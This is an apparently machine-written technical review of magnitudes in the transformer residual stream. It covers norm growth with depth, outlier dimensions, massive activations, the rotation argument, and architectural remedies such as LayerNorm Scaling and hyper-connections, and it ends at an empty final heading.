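# Magnitudes in the transformer residual stream: norm growth, outlier dimensions and massive activations

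## The residual stream, normalization and three kinds of large values

A transformer is the neural network design behind nearly all current language models. It splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words), gives each token a vector of numbers, and revises these vectors over several dozen layers to predict the next token. The residual stream is the vector that each token position carries from layer to layer. In Llama 2 7B, an open model released by Meta in 2023, this vector has 4,096 entries, or coordinates.

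In trained models, the residual stream vector grows longer with depth, a few of its coordinates are large on almost every token, and a few tokens have values thousands of times the typical size. Nothing in the architecture's design sets any coordinate apart from the rest, and the vector's overall length matters little. The large values make it harder to store a model in low-precision numbers. They are also a puzzle for anyone who studies a model's internals on the assumption that its coordinates are interchangeable.

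### Blocks that read and add

Each layer has two blocks. The first, attention, moves information between positions. It consists of several heads working side by side, and each head multiplies the vector at every position by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. To update a position, the head takes the dot product of that position's query with its own key and with every earlier key, then divides by the square root of the head's width. The results are scores, which the softmax function turns into weights:

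weight_j = exp(s_j) / (exp(s_1) + exp(s_2) + …)

The weights are positive and sum to one. For example, scores of 2, 1 and 0 give weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The head's output is the weighted average of the values, and one more matrix combines the outputs of all the heads. Because the weights sum to one, a head must always attend to some token. This constraint is relevant to the attention sink, a token that takes a large share of attention from many heads whatever its content.

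The feed-forward block works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix to widen it, typically by a factor of three or four, applies a nonlinear function to the entries, and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the original width.

Neither block overwrites the stream. With h for the vector at one position and F for the block, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, write the update common to most major open models as

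h_next = h + F(Norm(h))

where Norm rescales the vector to a fixed size. (In an attention block, F also takes in the normalized vectors of earlier positions.) This arrangement is the pre-norm transformer. The original transformer of 2017 and Google's BERT were post-norm: they normalized the sum after each addition. Xiong, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture*, showed that post-norm gives large gradients near the output at the start of training, which forces a slow warm-up of the learning rate, while pre-norm gradients are well behaved from the start. A pre-norm model needs one extra normalization, after the last block and before the prediction.

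Post-norm resets the size of the residual stream at every step, but a pre-norm model does not rescale the stream itself between the first block and the last, so its size can grow with depth. *Peri-LN* (2025), which compares normalization placements, lists the size of the hidden state as mostly constant under post-norm and growing exponentially with depth under pre-norm.

At any depth, the residual stream is the sum of the token's initial vector and the outputs of all blocks so far. A large value that one block writes therefore stays until a later block adds its opposite. *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* argues that this sum does not make the network linear along the stream. Adding a vector v at one layer does not simply add v at all later layers, because it changes the input to every later block, and those blocks respond nonlinearly, in part because of the normalization.

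### What normalization removes

Two versions of Norm are in wide use. Ba, Kiros and Hinton (2016), in *Layer Normalization*, introduced the older one:

LayerNorm(h)_i = g_i · (h_i − μ) / σ + b_i

Here μ is the mean of the vector's d coordinates, σ is their standard deviation, and g_i and b_i are a learned gain and a learned offset for coordinate i. Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, guessed that the rescaling did the useful work and the subtraction of the mean did not. Their version drops the mean and the offset:

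RMSNorm(h)_i = g_i · h_i / RMS(h), with RMS(h) = √((h_1² + … + h_d²) / d)

"Root Mean Square Layer Normalization" reports that RMSNorm performed about as well as LayerNorm in its tests and cut running time by 7% to 64%. The Llama models use RMSNorm, as do many later open models.

Multiplying h by any positive number c also multiplies its RMS by c, so c cancels. The vectors (3, 4) and (300, 400) both become (0.85, 1.13) when the gains are one. A block therefore receives the direction of the stream but not its length, apart from the effect of a tiny constant that implementations add to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. The same holds for LayerNorm, since μ and σ also scale with the input. The final normalization likewise prevents the stream's length from affecting the prediction.

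The length of h does not affect a block's output, but it does affect how much adding that output changes the stream's direction. Suppose a block writes a vector of length 1 at right angles to the stream. If the stream has length 10, its direction turns by almost 6 degrees; if it has length 100, by about half a degree. When the stream has grown with depth, later blocks must therefore write larger vectors to have the same influence on what the blocks after them receive.

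### The rotation argument

The argument for treating all coordinates alike relies on a symmetry. Let R be an orthogonal matrix, meaning that RᵀR is the identity. R rotates vectors, possibly with a reflection, and preserves their lengths. Assume for now that the network uses RMSNorm with all gains equal to one. We then change the network as follows.

1. Replace every initial token vector h by Rh.
2. Replace every matrix W that reads from the stream by WRᵀ. This covers the query, key and value matrices, the first feed-forward matrices, and the matrix that produces the final prediction.
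3. Replace every matrix V that writes to the stream by RV.

The new network computes the same function as the original. Since ‖Rh‖² = hᵀRᵀRh = hᵀh = ‖h‖², normalization divides by the same RMS as before, and Norm(Rh) = R Norm(h). A reading matrix then gives WRᵀR Norm(h) = W Norm(h), as in the original, so everything inside the block (attention scores, softmax weights, nonlinear functions) is unchanged. If the block's last internal vector is a, the original network adds Va to the stream and the new one adds RVa. The new stream becomes Rh + RVa = R(h + Va), which is still the original stream rotated by R. The same steps apply at every later layer, and the prediction matrix undoes the rotation at the end.

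Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024) proved this in *SliceGPT* and used it to shrink trained models. They rotated each model's residual stream onto its principal components, the directions along which it varies most, and deleted the least important ones. This removed up to 25% of the parameters of Llama 2 70B while keeping 99% of its performance on tasks given without examples.

The rotation R must be the same everywhere, because each addition combines vectors from different blocks. Gong, Zazo and colleagues (2026), in *ARO*, tested this on a randomly initialized transformer with about a million parameters. The largest change in its next-token probabilities was essentially zero with a shared rotation, but significant when each matrix had its own random rotation.

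R must also be orthogonal, at least up to a common scale factor. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) states the argument for any full-rank linear transformation. This is correct for the reading and writing matrices alone. With normalization between them, however, a transformation that stretches some directions more than others changes the RMS, so the cancellation fails.

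Real normalization layers can break rotational symmetry in two ways, by subtracting the mean and by applying learned gains. LayerNorm subtracts the mean, which removes the part of h that lies along the vector (1, 1, …, 1). A rotation moves that part to another direction, but LayerNorm still removes whatever lies along the all-ones direction. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that LayerNorm is therefore not symmetric under arbitrary rotations. The effect is slight, because rotations that leave the all-ones direction in place still work. That direction also makes the same angle with every coordinate axis, so subtracting the mean gives no reason for one coordinate to stand out from the others. In the test by Gong and colleagues, swapping RMSNorm for LayerNorm changed the probabilities very little. However, gains conventionally start at one, so a test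 on an untrained network mostly measures the effect of mean subtraction.

The gains don't prevent rotation, even though each one stretches a single coordinate axis, because a matrix multiplication always follows them. If D is the diagonal matrix of gains, the block computes W(D Norm(h)), which equals (WD) Norm(h). One can store WD as the new reading matrix, set all gains to one, and then rotate. The offsets of LayerNorm similarly fold into the next layer's bias terms. To handle the mean subtraction, Ashkboos and colleagues subtract the mean in the initial vectors and in every writing matrix, so that the stream always has mean zero and LayerNorm reduces to RMSNorm. The converted network gives the same outputs, and the rotation argument applies to it.

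Some recent models widen the residual stream from one vector per position to several parallel ones. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes one that mixes these vectors between blocks with learned weights. Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery* lists four such streams in Tencent's Hy4 of November 2026, alongside other new models that keep the plain update. The mixing weights combine whole vectors rather than acting on individual coordinates, so applying the same rotation to every stream before mixing gives the same result as applying it afterward. *Ablate and Rescue* (2026) points out that most methods for studying models assume a single stream and do not transfer directly.

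### What a privileged basis would be

A basis, or choice of axes, is privileged if its individual axes have special properties that random directions lack. The hidden entries inside a feed-forward block have such a basis by design, because the nonlinear function acts on each entry separately, and rotating them first would change the result. The residual stream has no such basis once the normalization gains are folded into the weights that follow. Elhage and colleagues conclude that a feature of the text should occupy an arbitrary direction and contribute roughly 1/√d of its size to each of the d coordinates, which is 1/64 when d is 4,096.

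This claim concerns which functions a transformer can compute and does not determine which of the many equivalent networks training will find. For every model with one huge coordinate, a rotated version gives the same outputs and has no huge coordinate, so the outputs alone cannot explain why the large value lies on an axis. Some part of the training process has to favour the axes. The gains are one candidate, because although they can be folded into other weights afterwards, during training they are separate parameters with their own updates.

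### Three effects in one table

The invented numbers below show a six-coordinate stream for the four tokens of "The cat sat on", at an early layer and then at a middle layer.

| Layer | Token | c1 | c2 | c3 | c4 | c5 | c6 | Norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | The | 0.5 | −0.4 | 0.3 | 0.6 | −0.2 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| Early | cat | −0.3 | 0.5 | 0.4 | −0.6 | 0.3 | −0.4 | 1.1 |
| Early | sat | 0.4 | 0.2 | −0.5 | 0.3 | 0.6 | −0.3 | 1.0 |
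| Early | on | −0.5 | 0.3 | −0.2 | −0.4 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Middle | The | 3 | 38 | −5 | 1,500 | 4 | −900 | 1,750 |
| Middle | cat | −4 | 41 | 6 | −3 | 5 | 2 | 42 |
| Middle | sat | 5 | 39 | −3 | 4 | −6 | 5 | 40 |
| Middle | on | −6 | 43 | 4 | 5 | −3 | −4 | 44 |

Norm growth is the general increase in vector length from the early rows to the middle ones on ordinary tokens. It does not come from any single coordinate. Even without column c2, the length of the vector for "cat" rises from 0.9 to 9.5, and the figures for "sat" and "on" are similar.

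Column c2 is an outlier dimension, a fixed coordinate that is unusually large on most tokens. In the middle layer it stays near 40 on every token, while the ordinary entries are in single digits. The values 1,500 and −900 are massive activations, which are extreme values in a few coordinates of a few tokens, usually the first token or a delimiter such as a full stop. The same two coordinates are unremarkable on the other three tokens.

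Rotation affects the three differently. It doesn't change the norm column, so norm growth is no evidence for or against a privileged basis. The outlier dimension would no longer stand out, because in a stream of realistic width a random rotation would spread a value of 40 over 4,096 coordinates at about 0.6 each. The massive activations would spread out too, to roughly 27 per coordinate, but "The" would still have a norm some forty times that of its neighbours. A massive activation therefore involves a token whose vector is unusually long, which is visible in any basis, and a concentration of that length along particular axes, which depends on the basis.

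Published work often uses "outlier" for both outlier dimensions and massive activations. Elhage and colleagues count any single value above 6 in absolute size as an outlier, whatever token it occurs on. Sun and colleagues use the word for massive activations. In *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks*, Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2026) apply it to massive activations, attention sinks and outlier dimensions, and call the outlier dimensions residual sinks. They measure these phenomena separately, which is justified because Alibaba's Qwen3-Next has a clear outlier dimension but no prominent massive activations. Outlier dimensions and massive activations can also share a coordinate. In the larger Qwen3-235B-A22B, coordinates 1806 and 1423 both exceed 1,000 on the first token, and coordinate 1423 is also large on most other tokens.

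## Norm growth with depth in GPT-2 XL

Heimersheim and Turner (2023), in *Residual stream norms grow exponentially over the forward pass*, measured norm growth in GPT-2 XL, the largest version of OpenAI's 2019 language model. GPT-2 XL is a pre-norm transformer with 48 layers and 1,600 coordinates in its residual stream. They had GPT-4 write dozens of strings that could plausibly have appeared in GPT-2's training text, added a few of their own, and recorded the norm of the residual stream at every position and layer. From layer 5 to layer 41, the norm grew by about 4.5% per layer, reaching about 4.9 times its layer-5 value. The curve for an ordinary token is nearly a straight line on a logarithmic axis. Their averages exclude the first position, where the software inserts an end-of-text token whose norm rises sharply in the early layers and falls again near the last layer.

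The pattern varied more among other open models. In the smallest ones, DistilGPT-2 and GPT-2 small, the norm grew faster than exponentially, meaning the growth factor itself rose with depth. The typical size of a coordinate in GPT-2 small rose from about 2 after the first layer to nearly 16 after the twelfth. In most of the others, the norm grew exponentially over long stretches of layers. In some models from the research group EleutherAI, which makes GPT-Neo and Pythia, the norm fell in the late layers.

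### Square-root growth and a constant factor

The norm should grow somewhat whenever a network keeps adding vectors. Suppose the initial vector and every layer's output have length 1, and each output is at right angles to the stream it is added to. By Pythagoras, the squared norm rises by 1 per layer, so the norm after l layers is √(1 + l). Figliolia and Millidge derive this result in *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026). In *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformers* (2025), Franke, Spiegelhalter and colleagues get the same square-root law on average by assuming that the outputs are random and independent.

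This growth slows as the stream gets longer. The table compares it with constant growth of 4.5% per layer, with both norms set to 1 at layer 5.

| Layer | Norm with fixed-size outputs | Growth at that layer | Norm with constant 4.5% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.0 | 9.5% | 1.0 |
| 11 | 1.4 | 4.4% | 1.3 |
| 21 | 1.9 | 2.4% | 2.0 |
| 31 | 2.3 | 1.6% | 3.1 |
| 41 | 2.6 | 1.2% | 4.9 |

The two curves are hard to tell apart for the first fifteen layers or so, and a short model could pass for either.

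The square-root law describes untrained pre-norm models quite well. *Peri-LN* tracked a pre-norm model with 1.5 billion parameters and found that the variance of the stream, which is proportional to the squared norm, grew linearly with depth at initialization. The exponential pattern appeared within the first 6.3 billion tokens of training.

A constant growth factor puts a minimum on what the blocks must write. If a layer adds an attention output a and a feed-forward output m to the stream h, the new norm is at most ‖h‖ + ‖a‖ + ‖m‖. Heimersheim and Turner rearrange this triangle inequality into a bound on the growth factor g:

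g − 1 ≤ (‖a‖ + ‖m‖) / ‖h‖

For g = 1.045, the sum of the two outputs must be at least 4.5% as long as the stream, and that minimum is enough only if the sum points exactly along the stream. If the sum is at right angles to the stream, it must be √(1.045² − 1), or about 30%, of the stream's length. The real outputs lie between these cases, because treating them as uncorrelated with the stream gave far too little growth and treating them as perfectly aligned gave far too much.

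Correlation among outputs is common in newer models too. *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* (Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein, 2026) compared layers in sixteen models, including Llama 3.1 8B and several sizes of Qwen3.5. In fifteen of them, the stream was more similar across depths than it would be if the outputs were orthogonal. Accounting for the outputs' measured sizes did not remove this extra similarity, but correlations between the outputs largely explained it.

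If the angles stay roughly the same from layer to layer, the outputs must lengthen at the same rate as the stream, by a factor of 4.9 between layers 5 and 41. Because each block normalizes the stream before reading it, doubling the stream leaves the block's output unchanged, so something other than the stream's length must make the later outputs longer. Heimersheim and Turner first supposed that growth compounds, with a longer stream producing longer outputs, because a head with fixed attention weights is a linear function of the vectors it reads. But those vectors have already been normalized, so they don't lengthen with the stream.

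### Larger weights or a hidden property

Two theories could explain why the norm grows with depth. The first is that training makes the weights or normalization gains larger by about 4.5% per layer. The second is that some property of the stream, such as the number of distinct features in the vector, survives normalization and makes layer outputs longer.

A toy example shows how the second could work. The vectors ½(−1, 1, −1, 1) and ½(−1, 1, 1, 1) have the same length, so normalization cannot separate them by length. One hidden neuron detects an alternating pattern and another detects a difference between the first and third entries. With large weights and a sigmoid function, which maps any number to between 0 and 1, the first vector produces (1, 0.5) and the second produces (1, 1), which is longer. The post gives the first output as (1, 0), but the sigmoid of zero is 0.5.

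A hidden property alone cannot keep the norm growing exponentially forever. Each block's normalized input has a fixed size, so the block's weights and gains set a maximum length for its output. If that maximum were the same at every layer, the norm could grow at most linearly with depth. Over 48 layers, however, outputs might start well below the maximum and climb towards it, so the theory needed testing.

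The tests looked for growth that does not depend on the residual stream. For attention, Heimersheim and Turner multiplied each head's value matrix by its output matrix. The product W determines what the head does to a vector once the attention weights are set. They computed its Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. For a random vector x whose entries are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, the average of ‖Wx‖² equals the sum of the squared entries of W, so this norm measures the typical length of an output. They found this relation numerically, and a commenter proved it. In GPT-2 XL, which has 25 heads per layer, these norms grew roughly exponentially with depth, at about the same rate as the norms of the actual attention outputs.

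However, passing a random normalized vector through all 25 matrices and summing the results gave a vector five times as long as the real attention output. The calculation ignores attention weights, which may favour the first token, and that token's contribution could be small. A random vector may also be a poor substitute for a real one. The real attention outputs also stopped keeping pace at around layer 30.

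For the feed-forward blocks, they fed in random vectors normalized to mean 0 and variance 1. The outputs grew at the expected 4.5% per layer, but only from layer 30 to layer 43, and were again much longer than real outputs. The random inputs activated about four times as many hidden neurons as real ones. The norms of the individual weight matrices rose far too slowly to explain the growth. The fraction of active neurons did rise exponentially, even on random inputs, but that trend ran from layer 5 to about layer 20.

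These results favour larger weights as the explanation but don't rule out the hidden-property theory. The growth on random inputs must come from the layers themselves, since every layer received the same inputs. But real and random vectors of equal length produced outputs of very different length, and the hidden-property theory requires this kind of sensitivity. The two feed-forward trends also do not explain layers 20 to 30.

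"Weights" here includes the gains, because the authors' software multiplies them into the matrices that follow. Later work suggests that the gains matter a good deal. Franke and colleagues found that the stream's norm rose with depth in a half-billion-parameter GPT model. They attributed the large outputs mainly to gains, since the training method limited the size of the other weights. Srivastava and Kanan (2026) found in *LayerRoPE* that the gains before the feed-forward block rise almost steadily with depth across 16 language models from nine families. In Llama 2 7B, about 99% of coordinates follow nearly the same rising curve.

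Srivastava and Kanan interpret this rise as a code for depth, in which a layer's gains identify its position. The measurements don't require that interpretation. Each layer already has its own weights, and any quantity that rises steadily with depth will identify the layer, whether or not the network uses it that way.

### Cancelling and overshadowing

The norm grows because the weights get larger with depth. Heimersheim and Turner's favoured explanation for why training would produce larger weights is that they let old information fade without being deleted. To delete a vector v from the stream, a block must add −v, but its normalized input contains only the direction of v, not its length. If each layer instead writes new content 4.5% larger than the last, old content shrinks as a share of the stream, by half in about 16 layers.

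One commenter objected that this explanation was disconnected from the measurements, and Heimersheim agreed that they had only a guess about why. The post does not directly compare cancellation with overshadowing. The guess also assumes that a block cannot learn the usual scale of the stream at its own layer. If it can, cancellation can be useful without being exact. A block tuned to the usual norm still removes about 91% of v when the norm is 10% higher.

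Norms seem fairly predictable in many models. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) found them tightly concentrated across prompts in seven models from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. But *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026) found moderate variation at the last prompt token in Llama and Qwen models, and substantially more in Gemma. Figliolia and Millidge point out that a pre-norm layer can match the norm only on average, and will write too much or too little for unusual tokens. So partial cancellation looks feasible for most tokens in at least some models, but exact cancellation does not.

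The norm falls in some EleutherAI models, which is evidence that blocks can subtract from the stream, since the norm can shrink only if outputs point partly against it. Heimersheim and Turner had not expected this, and suggested that these models might have learned to predict the normalization scale. A commenter noticed that all the decreases occur in the last two layers and suspected a side effect of the models' different tokenizer. The same reasoning would predict an anomaly in the first layer, but the plots don't show one. Either way, the decreases reveal little about the middle layers, where the norm grows steadily.

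Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) provide a better test in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* They measured the cosine similarity between each layer's output and the residual stream it is added to in Llama 3.1 70B, averaged over ten maths problems. A negative value means that the layer partly erases the stream's existing content, and a positive value means that it strengthens that content. The similarity was near zero in the first layer, mostly positive for a short stretch, and then largely negative until near the middle of the network, after which it was mostly positive. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) applies the method to more models and treats the change of sign as a marker of how much of their depth they use.

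This pattern fits the favoured explanation poorly. Blocks in the first half do write against the stream, which should be hard under that explanation, and blocks in the second half reinforce old content when they should be overshadowing it. The test is coarse, because one cosine summarizes thousands of directions, and a layer that erases one feature while strengthening another can have a cosine of zero. The cosine also doesn't detect new features written at the same time, as Csordás and colleagues acknowledge. Still, this evidence makes it hard to maintain that models avoid cancellation.

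Norms can grow under weight decay, which shrinks weights towards zero throughout training, even if the growth isn't useful. Training code often exempts the gains from weight decay, as Heimersheim and Turner noted in a correction, so gains can enlarge a block's output without a direct penalty. Before this correction, any exponential growth with depth in the weights of OPT and GPT-Neo, trained with a decay of 0.1, or Pythia, trained with 0.01, had seemed to be evidence that growth is useful enough to outweigh the penalty. *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (2025) proves an exponential upper limit on the size of pre-norm hidden states under weight decay, with a rate that depends on the decay's strength, but does not show that exponential growth occurs.

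*SiameseNorm* (2026) describes an experiment that bears more directly on whether norm growth is useful. Scaling up a pre-norm model's initial vectors from a magnitude of about 2 to about 45 flattened the early growth but worsened perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by 0.4. A small starting vector evidently helps, but perhaps only because it lets the first few layers change the stream's direction easily. That would not explain steady growth up to layer 41.

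Growth may also have no function. Zach Furman, another commenter, compared it to vanishing and exploding gradients, where repeating similar operations through many layers multiplies small effects. Heimersheim replied that pre-norm models largely avoid that gradient problem because every layer has a direct path to the output. Furman accepted this but still expected a connection, which nobody in the discussion worked out. Another proposal was that gradient descent mainly changes the last layers, but its author conceded that the simulation offered as support did not produce exponential growth.

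### Growth in current models

Measurements from 2025 and 2026 confirm that the norm rises in trained pre-norm models, but a single growth factor rarely describes the whole network. In Llama 3.1 70B, Csordás and colleagues found that the stream grew rapidly while the blocks' outputs grew more slowly. Relative to the stream, a layer's output stayed about the same size through the first half, dropped sharply near the middle, and rose again in the last few layers. *The Tell-Tale Norm* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) reports that in Qwen3 models the norm stays low and fairly stable for about three-quarters of the layers, then climbs steeply. An exponential curve on a linear axis can look much like this, so the description alone does not establish whether the growth is exponential or has two distinct stages. The paper also reports larger norms when a model reasoned step by step than when it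 answered directly, so the scale at a given layer depends partly on the task.

*Intrinsic Structure* (2026) reports that the norm grows by a factor of 4.3 in GPT-2 small, 1.5 in Gemma 2 2B and 4.4 in Qwen3-8B-Base over the layers it analysed. For the Qwen model it also reports a growth factor of 1.326 per layer, which would reach 4.4 in only about five layers and exceed 20,000 over all 36. That rate therefore applies to only part of the model. The 1.045 per layer for GPT-2 XL also applies to only part of the model, though that part covers three-quarters of its depth. "Exponential" accurately describes growth there and in similar runs of layers elsewhere. For trained pre-norm models in general, it is safer to say that the norm grows faster than the square root of depth, at a rate that changes with depth.

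## Norm growth and weak deep layers: architectural remedies

Many of the later layers in pre-norm language models contribute so little that removing one from a trained model, with no further training, often barely changes its test scores. *The Curse of Depth in Large Language Models* (Sun, Song and colleagues, 2025) attributes this "curse of depth" to growth in the residual stream's magnitude. If this is right, an architecture that limits the growth should make the later layers more useful.

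### Why a longer stream should weaken a block

A pre-norm block turns the stream h into h + F(Norm(h)). A small change in h reaches the result by two routes: the addition carries it forward as it is, and the block responds to it through Norm and F. The derivative has one term for each route:

I + J · N, with N = (I − hhᵀ/‖h‖²) / RMS(h)

Here I is the identity matrix, J is the derivative of F, and N is the derivative of RMSNorm with gains of one. The bracket removes any change along h, which normalization cancels, and the division by RMS(h) shrinks the rest. If F doubles small changes in its normalized input, a change at right angles to the stream produces a response twice its size when the stream's RMS is 1, but only 5% of its size when the RMS is 40. In the second case the block's derivative is close to the identity, so the block outputs its input plus a vector that hardly depends on that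 input.

Sun and colleagues extend this to a whole network. They write σ_l for the standard deviation of the stream's coordinates at layer l, and they bound the derivative of the last layer's output with respect to the first layer's input by a product with one factor per layer:

1 + A/σ_l + B/σ_l²

A and B are constants. If the variance σ² grows exponentially with depth, the factors approach 1 so quickly that the product stays below a fixed number however many layers the network has, and extra layers behave almost like identity maps. If the variance grows only linearly, the product keeps rising with depth.

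The argument's weak point is its assumption that A and B are constant, which means that blocks at every depth have weights of similar size. In the paper's formula, each layer multiplies σ² by about 1 + 1/σ, which adds about ½ to σ, so the norm grows linearly. Exponential growth requires larger weights in later blocks, as in GPT-2 XL, and larger weights also make J larger. If J grows as fast as the stream, the second term of the derivative doesn't shrink. The argument therefore shows how norm growth could weaken deep layers, but measurements are needed to establish whether it does.

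### Deleting layers one at a time

Sun and colleagues removed one layer at a time from Qwen3, Llama 2 and DeepSeek models and tested each shortened model on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. Removing any one of many layers beyond the 18th had minimal effect on the score. The researchers also measured how far the stream's direction turns between layers, as an angle divided by 180 degrees. Nearly half the layers of Qwen3-8B turned it by less than 0.2, and in Llama 2 13B the turn approached zero over the last third of the network.

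Angular distances near zero are good evidence of idle layers, but a distance of 0.2 is not. It corresponds to 36 degrees, and an output at right angles to the residual stream would need to be 73% as long as the stream to turn it that far.

BERT-Large, a post-norm model, showed the opposite pattern, losing the most performance when late layers were removed. BERT also differs from the other models in its training objective and the test used to evaluate it, so Sun and colleagues trained two Llama-style models with 130 million parameters that differed only in where they normalized. In the pre-norm version, removing almost any layer after the first barely affected accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions. In the post-norm version, the deeper layers mattered more.

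Models this small have little accuracy to lose. In Srivastava and Kanan's experiments, a pre-norm model of about the same size scored 35% on ARC-Easy, where guessing gives about 25%. Moving the normalization also changes the gradients throughout training, so comparing placements points to pre-norm as the cause but doesn't isolate the effect of norm growth.

### LayerNorm Scaling

The remedy that Sun and colleagues propose divides the normalized input of layer l by the square root of l:

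input to layer l = Norm(h) / √l

So a normalized coordinate of 1.2 enters layer 4 as 0.6 and layer 16 as 0.3. If F were linear, the output of layer 16 would be a quarter of its former length. But in attention, the layer's queries and keys each shrink by a factor of four, so the scores shrink by a factor of sixteen. This makes the attention weights more even unless training enlarges the query and key matrices.

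In a 130-million-parameter model, the change cut the variance in the final layer from as much as 175 to about 25. Perplexity fell by 1.0 to 1.6 at four model sizes from 130 million to 1 billion parameters. For a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 20 billion tokens, the final loss fell from 2.69 to 2.50. Deleting deep layers also did more damage than it did without the change, at least in the 130-million-parameter model, which suggests that those layers contributed more.

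It is odd that smaller outputs should make deep layers matter more. Under the square-root law, if each layer's output has length 1 and is at right angles to the stream, the stream has length 4 when layer 16 writes, so that layer's output is 25% as long as the stream. With LayerNorm Scaling, the output has length 0.25 and the stream about 2.1, so the ratio drops to 12%. The paper's theorem doesn't explain how this could help. Scaling changes the factor for each layer to 1 + A/(lσ_l) + B/(l²σ_l²). Since σ_l grows at least as fast as √l, the product of these factors also stays below a fixed number, whereas the paper concludes that it keeps growing. Any benefit to deep layers must come from how the weights develop during training.

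*Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* (2025) later applied LayerNorm Scaling in its own training setup but found no discernible improvement in the use of depth. The scaling instead concentrated computation in earlier layers.

*Bounded Hyperbolic Tangent* (Byun, Choi and colleagues, 2026) also changes the input to each block. It replaces normalization with a tanh function, whose output stays between -1 and 1, and scales the function's input to keep most coordinates out of the flat parts of the curve. This limited norm growth and made training 1.6% faster than with RMSNorm.

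### Controlling the outputs or the stream

*Peri-LN* normalizes each block's output as well as its input:

h_next = h + Norm(F(Norm(h)))

If each normalized output has about the same variance, every block adds a similar amount to the variance of the stream, which therefore grows roughly linearly. Google's Gemma 2 already used this arrangement. In tests at 400 million, 1.5 billion and 3.2 billion parameters, with five random seeds each, the arrangement lowered the loss by 0.09 to 0.11 compared with pre-norm and raised average benchmark scores by about two to three points. *Pangu Ultra* (2025), on a large model from Huawei, describes a variant whose output gains start at values inversely proportional to the network's depth.

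Other designs fix the length of the stream. The normalized transformer, nGPT, moves the stream partway towards each block's output and then rescales the result to length 1. Franke and colleagues replace most of this rescaling with fixed multipliers, which take less computation. If h and the block's output x are independent vectors of length 1, the average squared length of h + α(x − h) is 1 − 2α + 2α². For a step α of 0.1, the length is about 0.91, so multiplying by 1.10 restores it. The approximation works because the lengths of random vectors with many coordinates vary little. Their model converged up to 40% faster than a comparable GPT, and each step took under 3% longer. But the model also limits the size of the weights and drops weight decay and learning-rate warm-up, and Franke and colleagues attribute part of the benefit of normalization to easier optimization.

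Figliolia and Millidge store the stream's direction and length separately in their norm-agnostic network. Each block receives only the direction. The network removes the part of the block's output that lies along the stream, rescales the rest to a standard length, and multiplies it by a learned maximum α for that layer and a gate m between 0 and 1 that depends on the input. The update turns the stream by an angle whose tangent is αm, whatever the stream's length. The stored length grows by a factor of √(1 + α²m²). At the end, it makes the predictions sharper or flatter.

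Figliolia and Millidge compared standard and norm-agnostic models with 18 to 40 layers and equal parameter counts. The residual stream's norm was up to 120 times larger in the standard models. The norm-agnostic models had a lower loss at every depth, with a bigger advantage in deeper models. In the norm-agnostic models, the total angle through which the stream turned grew roughly in proportion to depth, whereas in the standard models it levelled off.

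This is direct evidence that later layers did more, but not that all layers should do the same amount. Among the starting values that Figliolia and Millidge tried for α, the best was 1/√l, which gives deeper layers smaller turns at the start of training. The design also adds gates, removes part of each output and changes how the model makes its predictions, so we can't attribute the gain to the norm alone.

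### Carrying the stream differently

*Hyper-Connections* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) replaces the single residual stream with several, which start as n copies of the initial vector. Each block takes a weighted sum of the streams as input and adds its output to each stream with a separate weight, while a small n × n matrix mixes the streams. The network learns all these weights and can also adjust them to the input. With four streams, a model with 7 billion parameters, of which 1.3 billion are active on each token, learned 1.8 times as fast as the baseline. Inputs to adjacent layers also became less similar. With one stream there was no gain, so adjustable weights on an ordinary residual connection were not enough.

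Unrestricted mixing can itself cause growth. A matrix that stretches some combination of streams by 10% at each of 60 layers would stretch it about 300-fold in all. *mHC* (2025) describes the resulting instability and requires the matrix to have non-negative entries, with each row and column summing to one. For two streams, such a matrix might keep 90% of each and take 10% from the other. *cmHC* (2026) explains that a matrix of this kind can never increase the combined length of the streams. Block outputs still add to them, so the constraint removes only the growth due to mixing. *DeepSeek-V4* uses the *mHC* version.

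The streams may mix less than the design allows. Alimaskina, Molodtsov and Beznosikov (2026), in *Analyzing Stream Collapse in Hyper-Connections*, found that after an early stage the mixing matrix often stays close to the identity. Most of the signal gathers in one stream, so the network behaves much like one with a single stream. Starting the streams from different values reduced this dominance and improved performance.

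Attention Residuals, from the Kimi Team at the Chinese company Moonshot AI, abandon the running sum. *Depth Memory* (2026) gives the input to layer l as a weighted average of the initial vector v_0 and the earlier outputs v_1 to v_(l−1):

a_l = Σ α_(l,i) v_i, with α_(l,i) proportional to exp(q_l · RMSNorm(v_i))

The vector q_l is a learned query for layer l. The weights sum to one, so a_l cannot be longer than the longest vector in the average. The outputs are normalized before scoring so that a long one doesn't get a larger weight just because of its length. Keeping every earlier output takes a lot of memory. A version that uses less adds up the outputs within groups of layers and attends to the group totals.

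Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Residuals*, trained a model with 48 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Output sizes and gradients became more even across depth, and scores improved on every task they tested. The Kimi Team also reports that the grouped version matched the loss of a baseline trained with 1.25 times the compute. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes another large model that uses the grouped version. Its developers kept a learned gain in the normalization because it improved performance, although it can bring back differences in size between the vectors being scored.

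### Does the growth cause the weakness?

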